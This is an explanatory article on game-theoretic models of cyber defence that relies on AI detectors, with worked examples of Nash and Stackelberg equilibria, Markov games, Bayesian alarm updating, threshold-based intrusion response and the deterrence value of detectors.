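# Game models of cyber attack and defence when the defender relies on AI

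## What is a security game, and where does the defender's AI model come in?

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A security game applies it to protection: an attacker wants to get into a computer system, steal from it or stop it working, a defender wants to prevent that, and each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Researchers have modelled computer networks in this way since the late 1990s. Newer game models give the defender AI, meaning software that learns from data to detect attacks, rank them or act against them. The defender must then also decide how far to trust this software, which the attacker can target.

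### A game with two servers

A company runs two servers, one holding its customer database and one its public website. Each night its only security analyst can watch one server, and an attacker can try to break into one. If they pick the same server, the analyst stops the attack and nobody gains or loses. If they pick different servers, the attacker gets in. A break-in costs the company 3 (say, in tens of thousands of dollars) at the database and 1 at the web server. The attacker sells access to either server for the same price, which counts as 1.

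The company and the attacker are the *players*, the numbers are their *payoffs*, and a *strategy* is a player's rule for choosing. The company's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Attacker tries the database | Attacker tries the web server |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst watches the database | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Analyst watches the web server | −3, 1 | 0, 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable here. If the analyst always watches the database, the attacker goes for the web server. The analyst then does better to watch the web server, which makes the database the better target again. Both have to be unpredictable, so each plays a *mixed strategy*, choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

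To find those probabilities, let p be the chance that the analyst watches the database. The attacker expects to gain 1 − p from trying the database and p from trying the web server, so it has no reason to prefer either target only when p is 1/2. Now let q be the chance that the attacker tries the database. The company expects to lose 1 − q if the analyst watches the database and 3q if the analyst watches the web server, and these losses are equal when q is 1/4. At these values, the company loses 0.75 a night on average and the attacker gains 0.5. Neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, writes the condition for any number of players as v_i(σ_i*, σ_−i*) ≥ v_i(σ_i′, σ_−i*), meaning that player i's expected payoff v_i from its equilibrium strategy σ_i* is at least as high as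 from any alternative σ_i′ when all other players keep their equilibrium strategies σ_−i*.

The company watches its most valuable server only half the time because each side's payoffs determine the other side's probabilities. The database's high value to the company leads the attacker to target it less often. A change in a defender's costs can therefore alter how often attackers strike, an effect that recurs in nearly every model of AI-based defence.

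The order of moves also matters. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the idea in 1934 for a leading firm and its followers. Suppose the company announces that its analyst will watch the database on 51% of nights, chosen at random. The attacker knows the odds but not which nights will be chosen. It expects a payoff of 0.49 from the database and 0.51 from the web server, so it always tries the web server, and the company's average loss falls from 0.75 to 0.51. This gain lasts only while the company keeps its commitment. Once the attacker always chooses the web server, the analyst is tempted to watch that server every night, and an attacker who expects the company to do so will ignore the announcement.

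The example so far treats each night separately. In a *dynamic game*, players act over time and earlier moves change what later moves can achieve. Suppose the web server holds a password that opens the database the following night, whichever machine the analyst is watching by then. The attacker leaves once it has the database or the analyst catches it. Breaking into the web server now brings the attacker 2 instead of 1 and costs the company 4. The attacker is indifferent between the two machines when 1 − p = 2p, so in equilibrium the analyst watches the database on the first night with probability one third. The web server gets more attention, although it is the less valuable machine, because it leads to the database. Markov games extend this to intrusions with many stages and uncertain steps between them.

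Zhu surveys all these forms and warns that equilibrium may be the wrong tool when encounters are short, systems keep changing and the players are still learning, as in many real intrusions.

### What defenders use AI for in 2026

A security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and deals with incidents, handles most day-to-day defence. Hubbard, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, divides this work into collecting data, detecting threats in it, sorting the alerts (triage), investigating those that matter and responding to the real ones, and sees AI changing every stage. AI is appealing because these teams receive more alerts than they can investigate. CIO Dive reports on a 2026 survey of 649 practitioners in North America, run by the Ponemon Institute for the AI company Crogl, which found that enterprises receive an average of 4,330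 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them.

Much of the newer software consists of agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. SC Media's *The agentic SOC* describes three from Google. One writes detection rules, another gathers evidence on an alert and returns a verdict with an explanation, and a third searches old records for intrusions that the alarms missed. According to the article, an investigation takes half an hour by hand and a minute with Google's agents. Defenders also use AI to find and patch software flaws, where the speed of human work is a serious limit. Verizon's 2026 breach report, cited by SC Media, gives a median of 43 days to fully resolve a known vulnerability. When the security company Darktrace asked where AI was having the greatest impact, 72% of respondents named threat detection, 48% automated response, 47% vulnerability management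 and 37% alert triage.

Surveys disagree on how many defenders depend on AI. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had those tools in a defined workflow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* covers a survey by the startup Strike48, which found 74% of security operations centres deploying agents, up from 36% in May, and 30% letting them act with high or full autonomy. Yet Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports research by the firm Flashpoint in which only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. These surveys can't all be measuring the same thing, and several come from companies with security products to sell. A fair guess is that most teams have AI somewhere in their tools, and about a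 third either use it in a defined workflow or give it high autonomy. Crowley's main worry is analysts who trust a tool's output without the skill to check it.

### Signal, target and purchase

The AI can enter a game model in three different places, and the two servers show how each one changes the play.

The defender's AI model can provide a signal that the defender reads. The analyst no longer has to guess where the attacker will go, because a detector covers both servers and raises an alarm on one. The analyst's strategy becomes a rule for responding to all alarms, some fraction of them, or none. Trust here means both the probability the defender gives to the AI's output being sound and the extent to which the defender acts on that output. These can differ, since an analyst may doubt an alarm and still respond because ignoring a real one would be too damaging.

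The AI can also be a resource that the attacker can corrupt. The attacker then has a move that the original game lacked, which is to mislead the detector or take it over so that it raises no alarm during the attack. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute, lists both confident wrong answers and manipulation by attackers among the risks of AI. An analyst who sees no alert will find it hard to tell whether the detector made an ordinary error or was manipulated, but the two call for different game models because only manipulation can be timed to the attack.

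AI can also be a capability that each side buys. Before any night's play, the company decides how much to spend on software that stops more break-ins, and the attacker decides how much to spend on software that makes attempts cheaper or more effective. Such a model may not include alarms, and AI enters it as a quantity that changes the odds of a successful attack. *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?* (Li and Liao, 2025) builds a dynamic game of this type around ransomware, malicious software that holds data hostage for payment, with AI on both sides.

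NIST's draft has a loosely similar division (securing AI systems, defending with AI, thwarting AI-enabled attacks), but it sorts an organisation's tasks rather than the moves in a game. A real detector has all of these roles at once. Modellers usually isolate one to keep the mathematics manageable, and their choice affects the results. For example, a spending model in which nobody can corrupt the AI will tend to make buying more of it look good.

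### What an alarm is worth

A detector's *detection rate* is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that do. If these rates are 90% and 5%, and 1% of all events are attacks, then 10,000 events include 100 attacks, and 90 of those set off an alarm. The other 9,900 events are harmless, and 5% of them, or 495, also set off an alarm. Of the 585 alarms, 90 come from attacks, or about 15%.

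Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

The 1% is the *prior*, the probability of an attack before any evidence, and the 15% is the *posterior*, the probability after the alarm. The alarm is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.90/0.05 = 18, from 1:99 to 18:99. An attack is still unlikely because the starting odds were so low.

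Most people guess far too high on problems like this because they overlook how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson worked out its consequences for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if the detector flagged all 20 of those records, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two alarms in three to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real.

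The posterior depends more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. With an attack rate of 1%, raising detection from 90% to 100% increases the posterior from 15% to only 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% increases it to 48%. Low posteriors are common in practice. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts connected with AI rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 5.8% of them were real security risks.

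Axelsson thought that so many false alarms would teach the person on duty to ignore them all. He had no experiments from computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He also cited a piece of security lore from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms, and so exploit their lost trust in the alarm rather than tamper with the hardware.

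Axelsson held the number of intrusions at two a day, just as the worked example holds attacks at 1% of events. In a game, the attacker chooses that number, taking into account how the defender responds to alarms. If analysts stop responding, attacking becomes more worthwhile and attacks become more common. If they reach 10% of events, two in three of the same detector's alarms are real, and responding makes sense again. The model therefore has to solve for the attack rate and the defender's trust together, as the server game did for the two players' probabilities.

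Bayes' rule also applies in a *signalling game*, where an informed player sends a message and another decides how to act on it. Zhu's example is the honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to lure intruders. The defender knows whether a machine is real and chooses how it looks to the attacker, who uses that appearance to revise its belief and decide whether to attack. In equilibrium, each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from the strategies in use. The roles are reversed when the attacker may control the defender's detector, because an alarm, or the absence of one, is then a message to the defender from a sender who may be hostile.

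### How games came into computer security

Axelsson's calculation did not include a thinking opponent, but researchers were just starting to model one. Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, review the early work. In 1997 Paul Syverson suggested using stochastic games to reason about "good" nodes fighting "evil" ones in a network. David Burke's 1999 master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology used repeated games to study information warfare. In 2000 R. Browne used a static game, with a single round of choices, to analyse a team defending three computers against worms, where each member chose whether to run a detector. Lye and Wing modelled an attacker and the administrator of a small network as players in a dynamic game with 18 states, and computed a Nash equilibrium.

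Game models then began to include detectors. According to *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* (2021), Alpcan and Basar modelled a game between an attacker and an intrusion detection system in a sensor network. Zhu and Rass's tutorial *Game Theory Meets Network Security* (2018), given at one of the main computer-security conferences, covered dynamic games, games in which players lack information about each other, and mechanism design, which means setting rules so that self-interested players behave as the designer wants. Some recent work uses game theory to guide the AI itself. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), the attacker picks a hidden entry point and a path through the network while the defender inspects at random, and the equilibrium of that game guides an AI system.

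Adding AI to the defender's side of these game models raises three questions. The first is how far a defender should act on the output of a model that is often wrong and may be under the attacker's control, when the attacker will adjust to whatever the defender decides. The second is how much to spend on AI when the attacker is investing too, and whether the money should go into *detection*, which finds and responds to attacks under way, or *prevention*, which removes the possibility of an attack beforehand. The third is what weak points the defender creates by relying on AI, such as a detector that an attacker can retrain or take over, or a fault that many defenders share because they bought the same model.

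## How do games model an intrusion that unfolds over time?

An intruder rarely does damage as soon as it enters a network. It maps the network, takes over more machines and waits for a good moment, while the defender looks for signs of it and decides when to step in. The two-night server game covered one such step. A real intrusion has no fixed end, so a model needs a way to value a position from which play may continue indefinitely.

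### Markov games and Shapley's equation

A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, does this with a handful of parts. Chowdhary, Sengupta and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive MTD Security using Markov Game Modeling*, defined one for a small cloud network, which serves as an example:

- The *states* record how far the intrusion has got. The intruder starts with an ordinary user's rights on a directory server and wants full control of a file server.
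- Each player has a set of *actions* in every state. The intruder can exploit a flaw or do nothing, and the administrator can monitor a server or leave it alone.
- The *transition probability* τ(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the chance of moving from state s to state s′ when the intruder plays a₁ and the administrator plays a₂.
- The *reward* R(s, a₁, a₂) goes to the intruder. The game is *zero-sum*, so the administrator loses whatever the intruder gains. Exploiting the directory server brings the intruder 5 if nobody is monitoring it and −5 if somebody is.
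- The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step that a player has to wait for it. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that the game carries on to the next step.

The next state depends only on the current state and the actions, however the players got there. That is the "Markov" part.

Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in the early 1950s. His equation for the value V(s) of being in state s is

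V(s) = val [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ τ(s, a₁, a₂, s′) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and "val" is the value of a one-round zero-sum game: the average payoff that the intruder can guarantee itself when both players mix their actions as well as possible. Each state becomes a small table like the one for the two servers, with the future folded into the payoffs. V appears on both sides, but a simple procedure finds it. Set V to zero everywhere, compute the right-hand side, put the results back in and repeat. If γ is below 1, each pass shrinks the remaining error by at least that factor, so the numbers settle on a single answer. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Shapley's work also contains the first proof that such a game has equilibrium strategies that depend only on the current state.

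Early security papers used these games to decide where to put detectors. Chowdhary and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which of 100 known flaws on three machines to protect. When the administrator covered about half of the vulnerable states, the intruder's reward was around 65 if the administrator protected the most severe flaws first, and 30 if the administrator used the game to choose. *A Markov Game Model for AI-based Cyber Security Attack Mitigation* later gave the intruder a neural network that estimates the shortest route to its target. Both papers took their payoffs from published severity scores for software flaws, which are at best a rough guide to what an attacker gains.

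### Search or wait

Suppose that an intruder is hidden in a company's network and that the company knows it. In each round the defender either searches, at a cost of 1, or waits. The intruder either strikes or hides. A strike costs the defender 10 if the defender is waiting, and the game ends. A search catches an intruder who is striking, which also ends the game, but misses one who is hiding. Write g for the discount factor and V for the defender's expected total cost. There is only one state to value, so Shapley's equation reduces to one table of costs to the defender:

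| | Intruder strikes | Intruder hides |
|---|---|---|
| Defender searches | 1 | 1 + gV |
| Defender waits | 10 | gV |

Let p be the chance that the defender searches. Striking yields the intruder p + 10(1 − p) on average and hiding yields p + gV. The intruder is indifferent when 10(1 − p) = gV, and the value is then V = p + gV, so p = (1 − g)V. Substituting this into the indifference condition gives

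V = 10 / (10 − 9g)

| g | Defender's expected cost | Chance of searching in a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 9% |

The step-by-step procedure gets to the same place: for g = 0.9 it produces 1, then 1.81, 2.47 and 3.00, and climbs towards 5.26.

With g at 0, the intruder has only the current round, so hiding gains nothing and the defender can search every time for a loss of 1. With g at 0.9, the intruder can wait, and a defender who searched in every round would lose 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, without ever finding anybody. A defender who never searched would lose 10 straight away. Randomising between searching and not searching reduces the expected loss to 5.26. Persistence favours the intruder because the defender loses something with every search, while the intruder loses nothing by waiting.

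The intruder strikes in 10% of rounds whatever the value of g. Searching lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the intruder strikes, so at this rate the defender does equally well by searching or waiting. If g is the chance that a hiding intruder still has access in the next round, then at g = 0.9 about a quarter of intruders strike successfully and the defender catches slightly more than a quarter. The rest lose their access in some other way, for instance when somebody reinstalls a machine.

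Much of the intruder's advantage comes from the assumption that a search never finds an intruder who is lying low. If a search instead finds such an intruder one time in five, then at g = 0.9 the defender's expected cost falls from 5.26 to 3.20. The defender searches in 76% of rounds instead of 53%, and the intruder strikes in only 4.5% of rounds. Even a modest ability to find quiet intruders helps the defender a lot when they can stay for a long time, and defenders hope to get this ability from AI.

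Time can also help the intruder by giving it periods when the defender is inactive. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the intruder uses these periods to move along a path towards a critical machine, and the defender interrupts it at random moments. The defender can also commit first to a plan for placing detectors, which the intruder is assumed to know, so the model is a Stackelberg game as well as a dynamic one.

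### When the defender can't see the state

The search-or-wait defender knows that it has an intruder. Chowdhary and colleagues also let both players see the state, so their administrator learns at once when an exploit has worked. Most defenders, however, have to work out whether there is an intruder from alarms, some of which are false.

In a *partially observed* game, the defender keeps a *belief*, which is the probability that the system is compromised given everything seen so far. It is the posterior from Bayes' rule, carried along from step to step. Take one server and the detector from the earlier alarm example, which raises an alarm in 90% of the hours when there is an intrusion and in 5% of the others. Suppose that an attacker breaks into a clean server with a chance of 1% an hour and then stays. Each hour the defender makes two calculations. It first allows for a new break-in, which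 turns a belief b into m = b + 0.01(1 − b). It then applies Bayes' rule. After an alarm the new belief is

b′ = 0.9m / (0.9m + 0.05(1 − m))

If the defender is initially certain that a server is clean, one alarm raises its belief that the server is compromised to 15%. A second alarm in the next hour raises it to 78%, and a third to 98%. If the hour after the first alarm is quiet, the belief drops to 2%. These figures assume that each alarm is independent evidence. If a faulty backup job sets off the detector every hour, the second and third alarms add almost no information, and the defender becomes too confident that the server is compromised.

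The 1% in this calculation describes what the attacker does. Hammar and Stadler's general formula, from work described in the next part, replaces the 1% with the attacker's whole strategy. The belief and the strategies therefore have to be solved for together, like the attack rate and the defender's trust in the earlier alarm example.

How long the defender collects evidence also matters. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes earlier experiments on a related game. In them, an equilibrium was unlikely to exist when the defender always decided after the same number of observations, but likely when the defender kept observing until the evidence was strong enough.

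### Intrusion response as a stopping problem

In an *optimal stopping* problem, a player chooses when to act as evidence accumulates. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models intrusion response this way for both players. The attacker decides when to begin an intrusion and when to abandon it. The defender decides when to take each of seven measures, in a fixed order from least to most drastic. It first revokes user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, then drops four classes of suspicious traffic, and finally closes the gateway to everyone, including clients. The defender is rewarded for taking a measure during an intrusion, and penalised for taking one when there is none and for every time-step that an intrusion continues.

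The defender's best strategy against any given attacker is a set of thresholds. With l measures left, the defender takes the next one exactly when its belief reaches a level α_l, where α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α₇. The defender must therefore be at least as certain for each measure as for the one before, and most certain for the last, which is closing the gateway.

The reason is easiest to see when the defender has one measure left. The payoff from acting now is a straight line in the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way, because it is an average of the payoffs with and without an intrusion. The defender's best achievable payoff is a curve that sags in the middle, since a defender who is nearly certain either way can choose better than one in doubt. The curve never lies below the line, because acting now is always an option, so the two can meet only along a single stretch. If acting is right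 when an intrusion is certain, that stretch runs from some threshold up to 100%. The theorem for several measures also requires that higher alert counts point more strongly towards an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler tested this condition on their own data with about 72 million comparisons, and almost all were consistent with it.

This model represents trust in two parts. The detector's assumed behaviour determines how far an alarm shifts the defender's belief, and the threshold determines how strong that belief must be before the defender acts. Working out what a single alarm justifies is simpler in a one-shot game, where the defender cannot wait for more evidence.

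The attacker also has thresholds. It begins an intrusion only when the defender is unlikely to act, and gives up when the defender is likely to act. This requires knowing the defender's belief, so in the game the attacker sees the alerts, the true state and everything the defender has done. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but it fits an insider and makes the game easier to solve.

*Adaptive Learning for Moving Target Defence* (2025) reaches the same threshold result for a defender who keeps changing a system's configuration so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

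### Learning the thresholds

Computing an exact equilibrium of a partially observed game is generally infeasible, but thresholds make it possible to approximate one with little computation, because they reduce the defender's strategy to seven numbers and the attacker's to fourteen. Hammar and Stadler find these numbers by *fictitious self-play*, in which a program plays both sides against itself. The program starts with random thresholds. It nudges all of one player's thresholds up or down at once, simulates the game both ways, and moves them in the direction that gives that player a higher reward. After many nudges, it has a good reply to the opponent's current strategy. It then does the same for the other player. Each player's new strategy is a random mixture of all the good replies found so far, and the process repeats.

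The researchers measure how close the result is to a Nash equilibrium by adding up what each player could still gain by switching to their best reply. This sum, which is zero at equilibrium, fell to small values within about 100 rounds. A full run of 500 rounds took five hours.

To simulate alerts with and without an intrusion, Hammar and Stadler collected data from a working copy of a 31-device network. It ran real server software, the open-source detector Snort, and automated clients that arrived at an average rate of 20 every 30 seconds. They recorded the alerts in 23,000 time-steps of 30 seconds each and fitted a probability curve to the alert scores for each case. Both curves lie mostly below 1,000, so a typical score is weak evidence either way, and only very high scores clearly indicate an intruder.

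They then tested the learned strategies on the copy. Intrusions lasted two time-steps, or one minute, on average against the learned defender, and three against a rule that took a measure once Snort had dropped 100 packets. Intrusions had almost no length against a rule that reacted to any alert, but only because that rule tended to use up all seven measures before an attack began. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted, while the learned strategy improved. It blocked the largest share of the attacker's traffic, but it also blocked slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule.

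The difference between a minute and a minute and a half is a modest gain. The attacker was also only partly strategic, because it chose when to start and stop but ran scans, password guesses and known exploits in random order in between.

The defender's expected payoff was lowest when it believed an intrusion was about 25% likely, rather than at 50%, where it is most uncertain. Hammar and Stadler's explanation is that the attacker wants the defender to be in doubt, but a defender who is too suspicious will use its defensive measures before the attack has begun. If they are right, a detector that keeps the defender mildly suspicious most of the time is close to ideal for the attacker.

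*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) applied the same method to a wider range of tasks: controlling traffic, dividing a network into zones, recovering compromised copies of a service and choosing how many copies to run. The learned strategies beat fixed ones, including a rule that blocked traffic whenever the belief passed 75%, and did only slightly worse on the working copy of the network than in simulation. That small gap is encouraging, but the simulation's data came from the same working copy. Nobody has run the strategies on a production network, which Hammar attributes to safety and operational reasons.

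In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) modelled an industrial control system with three control-room computers and two water tanks. Their defender sees only counts of network packets. The model has thousands of states, too many to compute with the defender's full belief, so they approximate the belief with a sample of possible states. For all three types of attack, the resulting strategy performed nearly as well as one that assumes the defender can see everything. But each attacker followed a fixed script, so this is a decision problem with one player. The same is true of recent language-model agents for incident response, such as those in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) and *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026). They plan the recovery from partial evidence of the attack,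 but no opponent adjusts to the plan.

### When the defender's model is wrong

All these strategies rely on assumed alert probabilities, and any error in them enters the defender's belief through Bayes' rule. In the hourly example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 18. Suppose a software update has raised the false-alarm rate to 20% and nobody has noticed. The correct multiplier is now 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, but the defender still uses 18. After two alarms in a row, the defender believes there is a 78% chance that the server is compromised, when the correct figure is 20%. After three, the defender believes 98%, when the correct figure is 54%. The error carries forward because each hour's belief is the starting point for the next. A defender who acts at 75% would take the server offline after the second alarm and be wrong four times in five.

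Mistakes about missed attacks are harder to notice. Suppose attackers have changed their tools and the detector now catches an intrusion in only 40% of hours. After a long quiet spell, the defender's belief settles at about 0.1% when it should be 1.7%, and nothing happens to prompt the defender to look again.

Hammar gives a general bound for a related error, in the probabilities of the system moving between states. If these differ from the true probabilities by at most α in total for any state and actions, and no reward exceeds β in size, then the predicted and actual values of a strategy differ by at most αγβ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Hammar uses γ = 0.99, so an α of 0.01 allows a gap of 99β. The largest discounted total a player could collect is 100β, so the bound is almost useless for games that last this long.

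His experiment is more encouraging. He set the attacker's chance of success on the working copy to 1% and trained defenders in simulations that assumed other values. The simulations then predicted the defender's performance badly, but the strategies did almost as well as before. A threshold can therefore be roughly right even when the simulation used to find it is inaccurate. He tested only one task and varied only the attacker's success rate, leaving the detector model unchanged.

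In his thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar calls it unrealistic to assume a perfect model of the infrastructure, an assumption his earlier papers made. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) drop it in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. Their motivating case is NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to ransomware. But its purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed an effective response.

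In the game studied by Hammar and colleagues, each player has a *conjecture*, a probability distribution over possible models, and the true model may not be among them. At every step the player updates the conjecture by Bayes' rule, then plans a few steps ahead as if it were true. Hammar and colleagues prove that, if the game stays the same, the conjectures concentrate on the models that best fit the observations. If play settles down, it reaches what they call a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where each player does the best it can given its conjecture and limited planning, and each conjecture is the best available fit to the observations that this play produces. Two players can stay there indefinitely with false beliefs about the game, because nothing they see favours another model they are considering. These errors arise without deliberate deception, and an attacker who feeds the learner false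 data on purpose can cause worse ones.

The experiments used a copy of a network with 64 servers. With two candidate models, one of them true, the defender settled on the right one after 5 time-steps when it was unsure how far ahead the attacker planned, and after 18 when it was unsure how many clients there were. When the number of clients changed at every step, it never settled on one model. The defender did worse the further its conjectured model was from the true one. Computing time rose with the number of candidates, from about 7 minutes for the shortest list to more than three hours for the longest.

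One test changed the detector's behaviour halfway through. At first, harmless clients caused a medium-priority alert 10% of the time and attackers 30%, so such an alert tripled the odds of an attack. After step 50 the two rates were swapped, and the same alert should have cut the odds to a third. A defender who kept the old model would have misjudged the odds by a factor of nine on every medium alert. The learning defender adapted. It matched Snort set to block only high-priority alerts at letting clients through, matched Snort set to block medium ones at stopping the attacker, and was among the best at both. But both versions of the detector were on its list of candidates from the start, so the test measured how well it recognises a change that somebody had anticipated. The attacker also attacked at every step.

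## When should a defender act on an AI detector's alarm?

Hammar and Stadler's defender could wait for more evidence before acting, but an analyst with a queue of alerts usually has to open a case or close the alert immediately. A one-shot game that models this choice can be solved by hand.

### The alarm game

*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) sets out the classic model. In each event, such as a user session on a company network, the user decides whether to attack. The detector has detection rate D and false-alarm rate F. The defender decides whether to investigate after seeing whether the detector raised an alarm.

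The defender loses 1 by investigating and 10 by missing an attack. Assume for now that an investigation always recognises an attack and prevents all the damage. The attacker gains 1 from a successful attack. If it is caught, a penalty of 2 leaves it 1 worse off than if it had not attacked.

Without a detector, the defender can only investigate events at random. An attacker gains nothing on average when the defender investigates half of all events. An investigation lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the event is an attack, so the defender breaks even when 10% of events are attacks. In equilibrium, the defender therefore investigates half of all events, and 10% of events are attacks. Over 10,000 events, the defender loses 5,000 by investigating 5,000 of them and another 5,000 by missing 500 of the 1,000 attacks.

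With the detector from the earlier examples (D = 90%, F = 5%), the defender can't investigate every alarm in equilibrium. If it did, it would catch 90% of attackers, so nobody would attack and it would waste its investigations on false alarms. It can't ignore every alarm either, because then every attack would be worthwhile. It has to investigate a share r of alarms that leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so 2 × 0.9 × r = 1 and r is about 56%.

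A defender who investigates only some alarms must be indifferent between investigating and ignoring each one, which means that exactly 10% of alarms are real, or odds of 1:9. Since an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, the odds before the alarm must be 1:162. One event in 163, or 0.6%, is therefore an attack.

This solution sets both parts of trust, as the defender believes an alarm has a 10% chance of being real and acts on 56% of alarms. The 10% is the cost of an investigation divided by the damage it prevents, so it doesn't depend on the detector's quality. When the attack rate was fixed, fewer false alarms made each alarm more likely to be real. In the game, the attacker responds by attacking less, so cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% reduces attacks from 0.6% of events to 0.1% and leaves the share of real alarms at 10%.

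If a detector with the same false-alarm rate catches only 40% of attacks, attacking is still worthwhile even when the defender investigates every alarm. To raise the attacker's risk of being caught to one half, the defender must also investigate one in six events that raise no alarm. It will do that only if 10% of such events are attacks, which requires attacks to make up 15% of all events.

| Detector | Attacks | Defender investigates | Alarms that are real | Cost per 10,000 events |
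|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% of events | – | 10,000 |
| D = 90%, F = 5% | 0.6% | 56% of alarms | 10% | 613 |
| D = 40%, F = 5% | 15% | all alarms, 17% of quiet events | 58% | 10,000 |

The strong detector saves the defender 94% of its costs, while the weak one saves nothing. But a much larger share of the weak detector's alarms are real, so a team that judged detectors by that share would pick the wrong one. *CORTEX* (2025) describes the very high false-positive rates that security teams face, and in the game a good detector can also have such rates. These rates are only weak evidence for the game itself, because Axelsson's calculation gives the same result whenever attacks are rare, whatever the reason.

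### The threshold, and where the value comes from

A defender who investigates every alarm and nothing else catches a share D of attacks. Attacking stops paying when D exceeds the attacker's gain divided by its penalty, which is 50% here. Above this threshold the threat of answering alarms is enough to deter. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, give a general formula for the attack rate in that case. With full recovery of the damage it is

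attack rate = cF / (dD − c(D − F))

where c is the cost of an investigation and d the damage from a missed attack.

Below the threshold, the defender also has to investigate events that raise no alarm. The weak detector already flags 40% of attacks, which leaves fewer among these events, so there must be more attackers before they are worth investigating again.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu split a detector's value into two effects. The *detection effect* is what the defender saves by changing what it investigates if attackers don't change their behaviour. The *deterrence effect* is the further saving or loss when attackers respond. If attacks stayed at 10% of events, the strong detector would cut the cost from 10,000 to 5,750 by improving the choice of what to investigate. Attacks fall in response, which brings the cost down to 613. The weak detector would cut the cost to 7,375 if attacks stayed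 at 10%, but they rise and bring it back to 10,000.

The 2005 paper concludes that a detector's value comes from deterrence and not from better detection as such. That is slightly too strong for this example, where better targeting accounts for 4,250 of the 9,387 saved, though that saving lasts only if attacks don't rise to cancel it. The strong detector makes investigating worthwhile while attacks are still rare, which keeps them rare. It doesn't catch a larger share of attacks, since the attacker's risk of capture is one half in every row of the table.

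A weak detector can increase the defender's cost. If an investigation recovers only 80% of the damage, the cost per 10,000 events is 12,500 without a detector and about 13,700 with the weak one.

Doubling the penalty to 4 leaves attacks against the strong detector at 0.6% of events but halves the share of alarms that the defender investigates, from 56% to 28%. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that laboratory experiments on similar inspection games confirm that higher punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. In the alarm game, a higher penalty also lowers the threshold, here to 25%, so the weak detector passes it and attacks fall from 15% of events to 1.4%.

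Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that detectors will be worth less in practice if penalties are hard to enforce. Some attackers risk only the cost of the attempt. If an attempt costs a fraction k of the prize, the ratio of gain to penalty is 1 − k. An attempt that costs half the prize gives the same 50% threshold as before. If it costs 5% of the prize, the threshold is 95%, so a detector that catches 90% of attacks is not good enough. Software that makes attacks cheaper therefore raises the share of attacks that a detector must catch.

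### Cheaper investigations and a cliff edge

*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002), which presents an early version of the model, predicted that detectors would become much more valuable if they also made investigations cheaper. AI now does this in some security operations centres. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the final decision. The researchers told the analysts beforehand to treat its output as decision support, not as authoritative.

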